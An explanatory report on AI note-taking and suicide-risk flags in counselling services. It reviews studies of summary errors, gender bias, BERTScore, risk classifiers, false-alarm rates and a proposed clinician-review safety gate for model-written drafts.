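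Human notes have errors too, and the Gold Coast trial suggests that an AI scribe can improve on routine notes. A senior clinician on the project team scored 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' own notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, though slightly less accurate. This seems to contradict the Berlin result, but the Berlin interviewers probably took extra care over reports they knew were part of a study, while the Gold Coast doctors were writing between appointments. A counselling service with hurried, patchy notes might therefore benefit from a scribe, even if a careful counsellor would write better notes.

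Nobody appears to have published comparable error counts for notes that a current scribe drafted from real counselling sessions. The error rates from general medicine are probably too low for counselling, because much of what matters in a session is indirect. The Berlin system did poorly with such material.

### Milder words for women

Some errors are too slight to notice in a single summary. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people receiving care in London. Meta's Llama 3 rewrote each one with the gender swapped, so that Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became Mr Smith with reduced mobility. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Both versions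 described the same needs, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

To measure these differences, Rickman used sentiment software to score how positive or negative each summary was, dropping one tool because it scored otherwise identical original texts differently depending on gender. Rickman also counted terms related to physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgement, and compared how often individual words appeared in summaries about men and women, correcting for the large number of comparisons.

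Gemma's summaries showed the largest gender differences. They were more negative about men and focused more on men's physical and mental health problems, while describing women's conditions less explicitly. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), the words "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men. Councils allocate care according to need, so the milder descriptions could lead to women receiving less help.

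T5 and BART showed some differences between men and women, while Llama 3, from the same generation as Gemma, showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma did worse than T5 and BART, which are five years older, so a service cannot assume that a newer model is fairer. The study produced 29,616 summaries; the figure of 29,616 pairs in the LSE press release is a mistake. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 93.7% of 16 studies confirmed gender bias, though the studies covered a range of tasks, including writing recommendation letters.

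It is unclear how far the result applies to counselling. The texts were short written accounts of the needs of people with an average age of 82, and there are now newer versions of Gemma. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would have made the situations no longer comparable. The study therefore cannot show whether a model softens a woman's account of abuse, which is what a counselling service would most want to know. A counsellor could not tell from her own drafts either, because she sees only one version of each client.

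### BERTScore and the missing remark

Human checking is slow, so developers often score summaries automatically. A common method is BERTScore, which compares the model's draft with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. A language model converts each word of both texts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, so "quarrel" and "argument" get similar numbers. The software then finds the closest match for every word in the other text. The score has three parts:

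- Recall is the average similarity between each word in the reference and its closest match in the draft.
- Precision is the average similarity between each word in the draft and its closest match in the reference.
- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference reads: "The client reports poor sleep, arguments with her brother and stress at work. She said that some mornings she would rather not wake up." Two models summarise the same session.

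Draft A: "The client reports poor sleep, arguments with her brother and stress at work."

Draft B: "She sleeps badly, keeps quarrelling with her brother, finds her job hard and sometimes wishes she would not wake up."

This example uses invented similarity scores but follows BERTScore's arithmetic. Draft A repeats 13 of the reference's 24 words exactly, and these score 1. The other 11 words, from the sentence it omits, have partial matches that average 0.5. Draft B covers everything in different words, with an average similarity of 0.8 in both directions.

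| Draft | Mentions not wanting to wake up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The draft without the suicide remark gets the higher score. In a longer note, the omission would barely lower the score. If the reference had 200 words and the draft matched all but those 11, its F1 would be about 0.97. The calculation gives a sentence about suicide no more weight than a sentence of the same length about work. Changing "she has no plan" to "she has a plan" would also have little effect, because only one word differs.

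The reference summary can also be wrong. If its writer left out a remark, a model that included it would score lower on precision for being more complete.

Yang and Ha report BERTScore precision of 62.13%, recall of 59.56% and F1 of 60.80% for KoAlpaca, the Korean model that generates summaries in the AI Hub package they examined. These percentages are average similarities, so they do not mean that 62% of the statements in the summaries were correct. The scale also depends on which language model makes the comparison, so a service could not use these scores to rank KoAlpaca against an English system. Recall slightly below precision suggests that the drafts missed a little more of the references than they added to them, but the scores do not show whether the missing words were about sleep or suicide. Yang and Ha therefore ran a separate keyword check on 139 summaries to look for omitted risk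 words.

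## How risk flags are produced and how often they are right

When a client says that some mornings she would rather not wake up, detection means deciding whether her words suggest danger, and prediction means judging whether she will later try to kill herself. Researchers use "risk assessment" for both, so readers can easily mistake a good result in detection for evidence that software can foresee suicide.

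### Detection and prediction

Researchers can test detection right after a session by comparing the flag with the transcript or with the judgement of clinicians who have read it. To test prediction, they have to follow clients for months and check official records for suicide attempts and deaths.

A system could detect every sign of suicidal behaviour and still predict suicide badly, because most people who show such signs do not die by suicide. Even among people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm, within a year about 16% harm themselves again and about 2% die by suicide, according to figures used by Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. If a system flagged everyone in this group, it would correctly detect self-harm in every case, but only about 2% of the flags would be correct as predictions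 of suicide within the year.

Other people die without having said anything that a system could detect. The University of Nottingham cites a national inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019, which found that 46% of those who died had been in contact with mental health services in the week before. Services had classified 80% of that group as low risk. Intent can also form after the transcribed session. NB Medical's *staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, a summary of NHS England guidance for family doctors, mentions evidence that people may have no planned intent minutes before they act.

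A counselling service mostly needs to know whether the client may be in danger now, and the transcript alone is not enough to establish this. Researchers therefore usually test flags for current danger against expert ratings, but experts disagree with one another.

### How software produces a flag

The simplest method is a list of keywords. Yang and Ha grouped theirs under self-harm and suicide, trauma and violence, and addiction. Software raises a flag when it finds a listed word, and anyone can check the list to see why. But it can miss indirect statements such as "I'd rather not wake up", which contains no obvious keyword, and it can flag figures of speech such as "my brother will kill me if I'm late again" and denials such as "I've never thought about suicide". Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, point out that mental health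 notes often express safety-critical information in indirect or negated language. A service can add phrases to the list, but each one brings its own false alarms.

A trained classifier learns from transcripts that people have already labelled, rather than relying on a list. Developers adjust the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The classifier can pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, but what it detects depends on what the labels mean. If they record a diagnosis of depression, it will learn to recognise depressed clients, most of whom are in no immediate danger.

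Developers can also use a general language model without further training by giving it written instructions and a transcript. Saha and Edgcomb demonstrate this by having a model look for self-injurious thoughts and behaviour in synthetic notes, including emergency department notes about children. They compare yes-or-no answers with scores from −3 (strong evidence against) to +3 (strong evidence for). Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a score distinguishes suicidal thoughts that ended years ago from an active plan. It also lets a service choose its own cutoff. A crisis line might follow up every case scored 0 or higher, accepting more false alarms because a missed case could be fatal.

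*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth method, a two-stage system that the company Sword Health built for chatbots. A small classifier screens each message along with the conversation so far and passes anything suspicious to a reasoning model, the "pass-gate". The pass-gate rejects metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events that contain no sign of current risk. In testing, it improved specificity, meaning there were fewer false alarms. It cannot recover a remark that the classifier missed, because it examines only what the classifier has flagged.

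The pass-gate's treatment of past events also suits a chatbot better than a counselling record. A client who talks calmly about an overdose ten years ago may be in no danger now, but a previous attempt is one of the most heavily weighted items on at least one standard suicide-risk scale, so her counsellor would want to know about it. A service could ask for separate outputs for signs of current danger and relevant history, so that filtering the first does not delete the second.

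### Inside the Korean flags

The AI Hub package that Yang and Ha examined contains three trained classifiers, one each for depression, anxiety and addiction. Each is based on KLUE-BERT, a Korean language model, and outputs a 1 or a 0. None flags suicide risk, although the dataset's labels include a field for suicidal content.

The depression classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a client and counsellor together speak 100 words a minute, a fifty-minute session contains 5,000 words. The classifier could then process only about the first five minutes, or less if many words are split into pieces. Developers can get round this limit by dividing the transcript and combining the results, but Yang and Ha do not describe doing so. Without that step, a client could talk about hopelessness from the tenth minute to the end of the session without affecting the flag.

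The classifier produces a number on a continuous scale. The code rounds it to 0, 1, 2 or 3, then converts 0 to "no" and everything else to "yes". Raw scores of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore give opposite answers, while 0.6 and 2.9 both give "yes", so the counsellor cannot tell a borderline result from a strong one. A service that wanted to miss fewer clients at risk could not lower the cutoff without changing the code. The output contains no probability, so nobody can check its calibration.

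The documentation reports accuracies of 71.43% for depression, 73.53% for anxiety and 66.67% for addiction, but no sensitivity or specificity. The full dataset has 484 sessions in the depression group, 487 in the anxiety group, 448 in the addiction group and 242 controls. On that mix, a program that always answered "no" would be right 70.9% of the time for depression, 70.7% for anxiety and 73.0% for addiction. The depression and anxiety classifiers would barely beat it, and the addiction classifier would do worse.

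The developers may have tested on a different mix. The official test split has 149 sessions, but none of the three accuracies matches a whole number of correct answers out of 149, so at least part of the calculation must have used other sets. Perhaps they tested each classifier only on clients with the condition and on controls, in which case a program that always answered "yes" would score 65% to 67%, and the classifiers would beat it by roughly two to seven percentage points. On either assumption, the accuracies are weak evidence of how well the classifiers tell clients apart.

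Even a correct flag might not help. A counsellor who is already treating someone for depression learns nothing from a flag that says "depression".

### Tests against human ratings

The Korean accuracies at least come from transcribed counselling sessions. For suicide risk, *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) also used real conversations, the complete text-chat histories of 100 female users, aged 14 to 25, of the German crisis service krisenchat. Four psychologists from the service's suicide prevention unit rated each history on the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, a list of 16 risk factors. Hopelessness, depression, a suicide plan, a recent loss and a previous attempt count triple. The total places a person at low, moderate, high or very high risk, and the sample had 25 people at each level. The scale counts risk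 factors and does not give the probability that a person will attempt suicide, so the study tested detection of risk rather than prediction of attempts.

The researchers gave the same 16 questions to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023. Their software cut each history into 500-token pieces and gave the model the five that best matched the question, so the model never processed a long history as a whole. They tried three prompts: the question from the scale's manual alone, with worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the results at the least random setting.

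| Prompt | Low-risk users rated low | Users above low risk rated above low | Very-high-risk users rated very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 93% | 49% | 6% |
| With examples | 50% | 92% | 31% |
| Step by step | 50% | 88% | 30% |

The very poor results in the last column partly reflect that a very-high-risk user counts as a miss even if the model rated her "high". A service could instead flag everyone the model rates above low risk, as in the middle column. With the plain question, the model would then miss about half of the people it should flag. With examples, it would miss only 8% but would also flag half of the low-risk users. The share of at-risk users flagged and the share of low-risk users left unflagged average 71% for both prompts, so the examples changed which mistakes the model made without making it better at telling the groups apart.

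The model did well on concrete items such as hearing voices, but with the plain question it recognised only 4% of suicide plans. In one step-by-step answer, it wrote that "the patient confirms having a plan for suicide" and still concluded that there was no explicit current suicidal ideation. The four psychologists agreed less with each other on high-risk cases (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on low-risk ones (0.91), so even an excellent model could not have matched all of them.

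Mixtral is several generations old, and stronger models have done better elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 detected suicide plans with a sensitivity of 62%, compared with 53% for clinicians, though its precision was somewhat lower. They also cite an analysis of crisis hotlines in which a language model outperformed manual assessment, with an F1 score of 76%. These results support one argument for flags, which is that clinicians miss some risks.

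*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) covered partner violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. The researchers surveyed 180 people about past experiences: 52 about suicidality or self-harm, 50 about partner violence and 78 about substance misuse. They rewrote each person's answers as a case in the present tense, using GPT-4 to help with the style. They then asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to name the type of risk and rate its severity.

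Both models identified the right type of risk in every case. The task was fairly easy. Each case contained exactly one kind of risk, and one published example explicitly describes a client who has suicidal thoughts and has made vague plans. No case was free of risk, so the study could not measure specificity, and a program that flagged every case would also have missed no risks.

The reference standard for severity was the participants' own rating of the highest risk they had faced. GPT-4 agreed with that rating in 80% of suicide and self-harm cases, 88% of partner violence cases and 83% of substance misuse cases, and Claude agreed in 78%, 86% and 79% respectively. Participants' ratings are good evidence of how dangerous a situation felt, but a clinician might have judged it differently. When 111 of the participants later saw the cases written from their answers, they rated the accuracy of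 those cases at an average of only 3.16 out of 5, so some of the disagreement about severity may have come from how the cases were written.

Agreement was lowest for suicide, which Vowels and colleagues think may be because people describe it less explicitly. In an earlier study of their own that they mention, a therapy chatbot identified risk in only a minority of the cases where a human coder did. That study used conversations rather than tidy case descriptions, so it is probably a better guide to how a model would perform on a counselling transcript.

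Areias and colleagues tested their two-stage system on 662 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated patient, generated from Reddit posts about mental health. Five psychologists read the conversations, and a conversation counted as risky if any psychologist flagged any part of it. Sensitivity was 92% and specificity was 85%. Accuracy did not fall in longer conversations, but the conversations averaged only 14 turns, far fewer than in an hour of therapy.

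The synthetic conversations may have been easier than real ones. For self-harm alone, the system raised no false alarms in them (100% specificity). On real Reddit posts, its specificity was 94% and its sensitivity 88%. Most of the authors work for Sword Health, so an independent test would be useful.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

Suppose that a service records 1,000 sessions and that 2% of them, or 20, involve current risk. Its system has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which is about as good as the results above. (All of these figures are assumptions.)

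- Of the 20 sessions with current risk, the system flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 sessions without it, the system wrongly flags 10%, or 98.
- The staff receive 116 flags, of which 18 are correct. The positive predictive value is 18 ÷ 116, or 15.5%.

The earlier hypothetical service had a less sensitive model, but about 30% of its flags were correct because 5% of its sessions involved risk. However common risk is, a flag multiplies the odds of it by the model's sensitivity divided by its false alarm rate, which here is 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9. The odds are 20 to 980 before the flag and 18 to 98 after it. This is a large increase, but the odds started so low that the flag is still probably a false alarm.

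Higher specificity raises the share of correct flags much more than higher sensitivity does. If the system caught all 20 at-risk clients and still raised 98 false alarms, only 17% of its flags would be correct. It would need a specificity of about 98% for half of its flags to be correct at the original sensitivity.

A test sample with an unusually high share of risk can make flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. Three quarters of the conversations in Areias and colleagues' test contained risk, and with that mix about 95% of the system's flags would be correct. If 2% of sessions contained risk, 11% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. At that rate, the figures from the Reddit posts would give 23%. Testing is also slow when risk is this rare, because a service would have to review about 1,000 sessions to find 20 at-risk cases.

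If each flag takes ten minutes to check, 116 flags will take more than 19 hours. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of a model that uses health records, found that the workload depends on the cutoff, on how a service handles repeated alerts about the same patient, and on how many of the risks clinicians already know about. Clinicians' existing knowledge is especially important in counselling, because the counsellor was present at the session. If she had already recognised the risk in 15 of the 18 clients whom the system flagged correctly, the service would be checking 116 flags to find three people it would otherwise have missed. That may well be worth 19 hours, but a service cannot use sensitivity and specificity alone to work out how many such people there are.

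### The dispute over prediction

In *Self-harm* (2022), NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, tells professionals not to use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or be discharged. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. NICE says assessment should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a risk formulation, which covers the person's history, the problems that could change, difficult events ahead, and what protects them.

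The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) argued that suicide risk tools have a positive predictive value below 5% and are therefore "wrong over 95% of the time". That error rate applies only to the people a tool flags. Because suicide is rare, the same tool could be right about nearly everyone it doesn't flag.

The guideline does not mean that a service must avoid session flags. A flag that shows the counsellor a sentence from the transcript and asks her to follow it up makes no prediction. A "high risk" label is different if it determines who gets help. So is a missing flag, if the service treats it as a reason to discharge a client who has harmed himself. (The guideline is clinical advice, and the law on software that infers people's mental states is a separate matter.)

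Many researchers hoped machine learning would succeed where older questionnaires had failed. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In cohort studies, which observe outcomes across a whole group of patients, the algorithms had the following results.

| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 46% | 95% | 17% |

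Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide and self-harm. The algorithms had classified more than half of the people who went on to die by suicide or harm themselves as low risk. Case-control studies, which compare people who harmed themselves with selected people who did not, gave a sensitivity of 82% for self-harm, but this design tends to exaggerate accuracy. Only three of the studies had a low risk of bias. The review concludes that the algorithms do no better than the older risk scales.

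A one-year forecast is also of limited use to a counsellor deciding whether to phone someone tonight, and shorter forecasts are harder to get right. According to Spittal and colleagues, about 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric facility harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even an algorithm twice as informative as the typical one in their review would be right for only 30% of the people it flagged as likely to harm themselves within four weeks.

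They also oppose using algorithms to pick out patients for further assessment. They think the algorithms meet one of 12 standard criteria for a screening programme and partly meet another. They would rather give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and effective aftercare. But they suggest AI could help to identify treatable problems, such as substance use, because these are much more common than suicide and so easier to find reliably.

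Most of these algorithms used health records and registries to predict events over months, rather than to detect something a client had just said. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against treating a session flag as a forecast, but weak evidence about whether software can find a remark the counsellor overlooked.

NICE's critics think it went too far. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that its evidence review drew definitive recommendations from very few studies. The inquiry's figure of 80% also doesn't prove that risk ratings contain no information. If services had rated 95% of all their patients low risk, for example, the ratings would have missed most deaths, but the other 5% of patients would still have died at nearly five times the rate of the low-risk group.

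In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest use of risk scores, in which a high score is a reason for the clinician to ask the patient about suicide. They cite research in which a statistical model combined with face-to-face screening did better than either alone. On this view, a false alarm usually leads only to a short conversation, so a low positive predictive value is tolerable.

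This defence is convincing as long as the flags add to the questions that counsellors already ask. Spittal and colleagues worry that risk assessment can be falsely reassuring, as it would be if a counsellor stopped asking unflagged clients about suicide. The counsellor would also lose a good source of information. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* reports that most risk scales used after self-harm performed no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of the risk, and some did considerably worse.

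### What clinicians did with alerts

Walsh and colleagues tested whether prompts for a conversation about suicide risk led to one, in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, which did not routinely screen everyone for that risk. When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details, but nothing the patient said, to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. An estimate of 2% or more triggered an alert, which happened in 596 of 7,732 appointments.

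The clinician got a small notice in the patient's electronic record in all of these appointments, and also a pop-up window in about half of them.

| | Pop-up | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better, but in more than half of the appointments where it appeared, clinicians still did not choose an assessment. The notice on its own seems to have had almost no effect. In the previous year, before either alert existed, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of appointments with similar patients.

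Clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to assess the patient in 121 appointments, but the notes contain an assessment for only 63 of them. In the other 58, some clinicians may have asked and not written it down, and others may have clicked whatever would close the window. A service that counted clicks would therefore report nearly twice as many follow-ups as are documented in the notes.

The trial was not designed to show whether alerts prevent suicide. The researchers found no recorded suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group within 30 days. The model had given the 561 patients an average risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts. Some attempts may never have reached the medical record. Extra screening is unlikely to explain the difference, because the group whose clinicians hardly ever screened patients had no recorded attempts either. The model was probably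 poorly calibrated and overestimated the risk for these patients.

The neurologists also had the advantage of seeing their alert at the start of the appointment, when they could ask the patient about it. A flag based on the recording of a whole session appears after the client has gone home, so a counsellor would have to phone her to follow it up. In the example of 1,000 sessions, 98 of the 116 calls would go to clients who were not at current risk.

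## The safety gate between draft and record

Yang and Ha tried some of the rules for their safety gate on 139 model-written counselling summaries, and at least one rule fired on 127 of them.

### How Yang and Ha built the framework

Yang and Ha worked from the AI Hub's documents on its counselling dataset, the released code of the KLUE-BERT risk classifiers and the KoAlpaca summary model, and a file of 139 transcripts, each with a reference summary and a KoAlpaca summary. They listed the ways these resources could cause harm, then compared the list with known problems from research on clinical AI so that it would not depend on their judgement alone. They did not build a model or try out their workflow with clinicians.

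The framework matches each failure to a control. Some failures could change how staff recognise risk, how they frame a diagnosis or what the record contains, and others could expose private information or leave nobody accountable. For any of these, the framework requires a control that prevents automatic use of the output, makes a person document a decision, or triggers monitoring or a governance review. For example, staff might trust fluent text too much, so the software must label its output as a draft and the clinician must actively confirm, edit or reject it. The service must also name a clinical owner, keep an audit trail and record which model version wrote each draft, so that it is clear who is accountable for an error.

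The resulting workflow has seven stages:

1. Data intake and deidentification
2. Running the model
3. The safety gate
4. Clinician review
5. Entry into the record
6. Monitoring after launch
7. Institutional governance

Six layers of control run across these stages: governance, data, model, output, human review and surveillance after launch. Yang and Ha mark which layers each stage requires and which only support it. The gate would work poorly without the other layers. For instance, if nobody recorded the model version, a service that noticed a run of bad drafts could not tell whether they began with a software update.

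### The seven checks

The gate covers seven domains, each with a condition that triggers it and an action that must follow.

| Domain | What triggers the gate | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Source consistency | The draft contains new diagnostic claims, unsupported facts or inconsistencies | Edit or reject the draft and document the reason |
| Self-harm or suicide | The source suggests either, but the draft omits or minimises it | Immediate clinician review, with escalation under the local crisis protocol |
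| Violence, abuse or trauma | The draft omits or softens such content or a severe threat | Clinician review and documentation of the risk |
| Addiction | The draft omits, minimises or wrongly reframes a risk such as relapse or withdrawal | Addiction risk review and a decision on follow-up or escalation |
| Overdiagnosis | The draft states or implies a diagnosis no clinician has confirmed, or uses stigmatising certainty | Edit the wording or reject the draft |
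| Privacy | An identifier or raw transcript text appears in the draft or logs beyond approved use | Remove it, report an incident if required, and keep the draft out of the record |
| Completeness | A required section is missing, or the draft is unusually short or long | Manual check before approval |

The self-harm check passes a draft that accurately reports a suicide plan. This is reasonable for a check on the draft, but a pass does not show that the client is safe. Yang and Ha separately require the reviewer to document a reason for the final decision whenever high-risk content appears, so a service should show the reviewer that content even when the draft passes.

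Two of the checks could also cause problems. When a client says she would rather not wake up, quoting her is often the safest way to record it. But a quotation is raw transcript text, so the privacy check could block the most useful sentence in the note unless the service approves short quotations in advance. The completeness check looks for sections on symptoms, risk factors, improvement factors and interventions "when applicable". If the software does not apply that qualification, the check will favour a model that fills every heading, including the risk heading when nobody discussed risk in the session.

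Yang and Ha intend the gate to check risk flags as well as summaries, but most of its checks need text. KLUE-BERT's risk flag is only a 1 or a 0, so the gate can't compare sentences with the transcript or look for missing sections.

### What fired on 139 summaries

Yang wrote the automated screening rules, and Ha, a psychiatrist, reviewed them. The rules flagged missing sections, missing risk keywords, critical keywords with no support in the transcript or reference summary, and diagnostic or medicalised wording. They also flagged drafts less than half or more than one and a half times as long as their reference summaries, but they did not cover privacy.

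The table gives the main results, with percentages calculated within each group of clients.

| Rule | All (139) | Depression (77) | Anxiety (31) | Addiction (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 127 (91.4%) | 75 (97.4%) | 25 (80.6%) | 27 (87.1%) |
| Medicalised wording | 76 (54.7%) | 42 (54.5%) | 15 (48.4%) | 19 (61.3%) |
| Unsupported content | 57 (41.0%) | 34 (44.2%) | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
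| Overdiagnostic wording | 44 (31.7%) | 27 (35.1%) | 9 (29.0%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Trauma or violence omitted | 21 (15.1%) | 15 (19.5%) | 6 (19.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Addiction risk omitted | 19 (13.7%) | 10 (13.0%) | 6 (19.4%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Self-harm or suicide omitted | 8 (5.8%) | 5 (6.5%) | 2 (6.5%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Yang and Ha instead calculate their group percentages as shares of all flagged drafts. They report that 59.6% of the drafts flagged for unsupported content were about depression and 26.3% about anxiety. These shares partly reflect the sample, which had more than twice as many depression cases as anxiety cases, so they don't show how common the problem was within each group. The rule fired slightly more often within the anxiety group, but one case in a group of 31 equals three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

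These figures count rule triggers, and nobody checked by hand how many were real errors. If a client says "I want it all to stop" and the draft reports suicidal thoughts, the unsupported-content rule could fire because the keyword appears in neither the transcript nor the reference, though many clinicians would accept the summary. The medicalised-wording rule covers terms for disease, treatment and patients, which may be normal in a hospital note. The rules would also miss some errors, such as an invented quarrel with a sister, because it contains no critical keyword.

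How often a check finds errors depends heavily on how strict it is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 medical consultations, some recorded and some scripted. One model proposed errors and two others judged them. When the researchers instructed the stricter judge to refute any proposed error it defensibly could, it upheld 9.3% of a sample. With a lenient instruction and the same evidence, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error rose from about 28% to 97%. The 91.4% in the Korean screening could therefore reflect very bad drafts or very sensitive rules, and that study cannot show which.

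The drafts may also be worse than those a service would get today. KoAlpaca is based on a Korean model with 12.8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading current models, and the released code prompts it only to review the counselling record and write a summary.

Checking that a note has a heading for risk does little to check what is written under it. Only 4 drafts lacked a risk section that the reference contained, while 21 lacked trauma or violence keywords. At least 17 drafts therefore triggered the trauma rule without triggering the missing-section rule, regardless of how many triggers were real errors.

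### Eight missing mentions of self-harm

The self-harm rule fired on 8 of 139 drafts, or about 6%. The model's miss rate is those 8 drafts divided by the number of sessions in which self-harm came up, not by all 139. If there were 16 such sessions, the model left self-harm out of half of them, but if there were 80, it left it out of one in ten. Yang and Ha do not report how many there were, though the AI Hub's labels for suicidal content could provide an estimate.

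Keyword matching may make the 8 unreliable too. A draft that says "no suicidal thoughts" contains the keyword, so a simple rule would not fire even if the client had described a plan. If a counsellor asks everyone about suicide, the keyword will also appear in sessions where the client said no, and a draft that skips the exchange may trigger the rule. (That could still be worth fixing, since the next counsellor would want to know that somebody asked.)

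Yang and Ha use a constructed example to show how they expect the check to work. The draft leaves out the client's hints of hopelessness, and the gate detects that high-risk language in the source is missing from the draft. The software then keeps the draft out of the record and requires a clinician to review it. The clinician goes back to the source, adds a non-stigmatising statement about risk if appropriate, writes a brief rationale and follows the crisis protocol if the danger seems immediate. The service also logs the case so it can spot repeated omissions of the same kind.

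Detection is the difficult step, and the example assumes that it succeeds. Keyword rules would probably miss a hint such as "they'd all manage better without me", for the same reason that keyword flags do. Applying the gate's criteria requires judging whether the source *suggests* self-harm, but the rules in the screening matched keywords, so the screening did not test whether software can apply the gate as written.

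In the example, the final record also stores the gate's flag, the reviewer's name, the time of the decision and the follow-up. This helps with accountability, but a false alarm about suicide would stay in a file that a court or insurer may read. At the rates in the screening, most clients would have at least one flag in their records. A service could keep the flags in a separate audit log and put only the clinician's conclusions in the note.

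### A gate that nearly always fires

Yang and Ha require a clinician to review every draft, so the gate cannot reduce the number of reviews and can only help by showing the reviewer where to look. A general warning that something may be wrong is no use when it appears on 127 of 139 drafts, and staff would soon learn to click past it. A warning that the client mentioned self-harm and the draft omits it would appear on only 8 drafts, which a supervisor could read the same day. The service would do better to rank the rules by how much harm a real error could cause than to check only whether any rule fired.

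Dropping the least important rules would help only to a limited degree. The gate would still fire on 57 drafts (41%) if a service kept only the rule for unsupported content.

The missing-section and length rules also cannot run in ordinary use, because they compare the draft with a reference summary, and services use a scribe so that nobody has to write one. Yang and Ha acknowledge the same problem for source consistency and say that services should check consistency against the original session or other clinical evidence. The section rule could use a fixed template instead. The length rule is harder to replace, because a short note may be right for a quiet session.

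Yang and Ha are also unclear about what happens to a draft that fails the screening. They write that a summary may go to clinician review "only if it has passed". On a literal reading, 127 of the 139 drafts would never have reached a reviewer. Elsewhere they say that a flagged output remains a draft until somebody edits, rejects or escalates it or adds a further assessment, and in their example the clinician reviews the draft because the gate flagged it. They surely intended the second reading, but a software company could build either. Under the first, a counsellor might never see a draft that left out her client's suicidal remark, or the warning attached to that draft.

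Yang and Ha reply to the main criticism in advance. They call the gate "intentionally conservative" and say that a flag should lead to structured review rather than automatic rejection or escalation. They also describe their length thresholds as unvalidated heuristics. Being conservative is reasonable for the self-harm rule, since an unnecessary review takes a few minutes and a missed plan could lead to a death, but it is harder to justify for a rule that reacts to medical vocabulary. More importantly, a gate can flag drafts constantly and still miss problems, and nobody read the 12 drafts that triggered no rule to check whether they were sound.

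Another test of cautious rules had similar results. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists set rules for replies by mental health chatbots, such as that a reply to someone in crisis must include a crisis resource. A language model answered 15 factual questions about each exchange, a text search answered a sixteenth, and fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict. Whenever the model was uncertain, the system used the worst-case answer. It left the reply unchanged for only 56 of 500 borderline but mostly harmless prompts. If every exchange with an uncertain answer had gone to a human, 431 of the 500 would have needed review.

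The advantage of such rules is that people can find out why they fired. Lyu and colleagues traced most of the unnecessary interventions to the assumption about uncertain answers, and calculated that without it the rules would block only 24 of the 500 replies. This illustrates why Yang and Ha recommend choosing the system that is easier to audit when two perform about equally well.

### Checking each claim

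Software can split a draft into individual claims and look for evidence for each. "The client reports poor sleep and has stopped taking her medication" contains two claims, and the transcript may support only the first. This check would find the invented quarrel with a sister, which no keyword rule could catch.

Checks of this kind perform well on medical summaries. *VeriFact* (2025) compared claims in model-written text with the patient's health record. In the best configurations, the software agreed with clinicians' final labels on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% and 84.7%. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of hospital summaries on which a checker's best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

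However, high agreement, like high overall accuracy, can hide poor detection of unsupported claims, because most claims in a model-written summary are true. *VeriFact* attributes its performance to how well it recognises supported claims. A service should ask how many of the unsupported claims the software caught.

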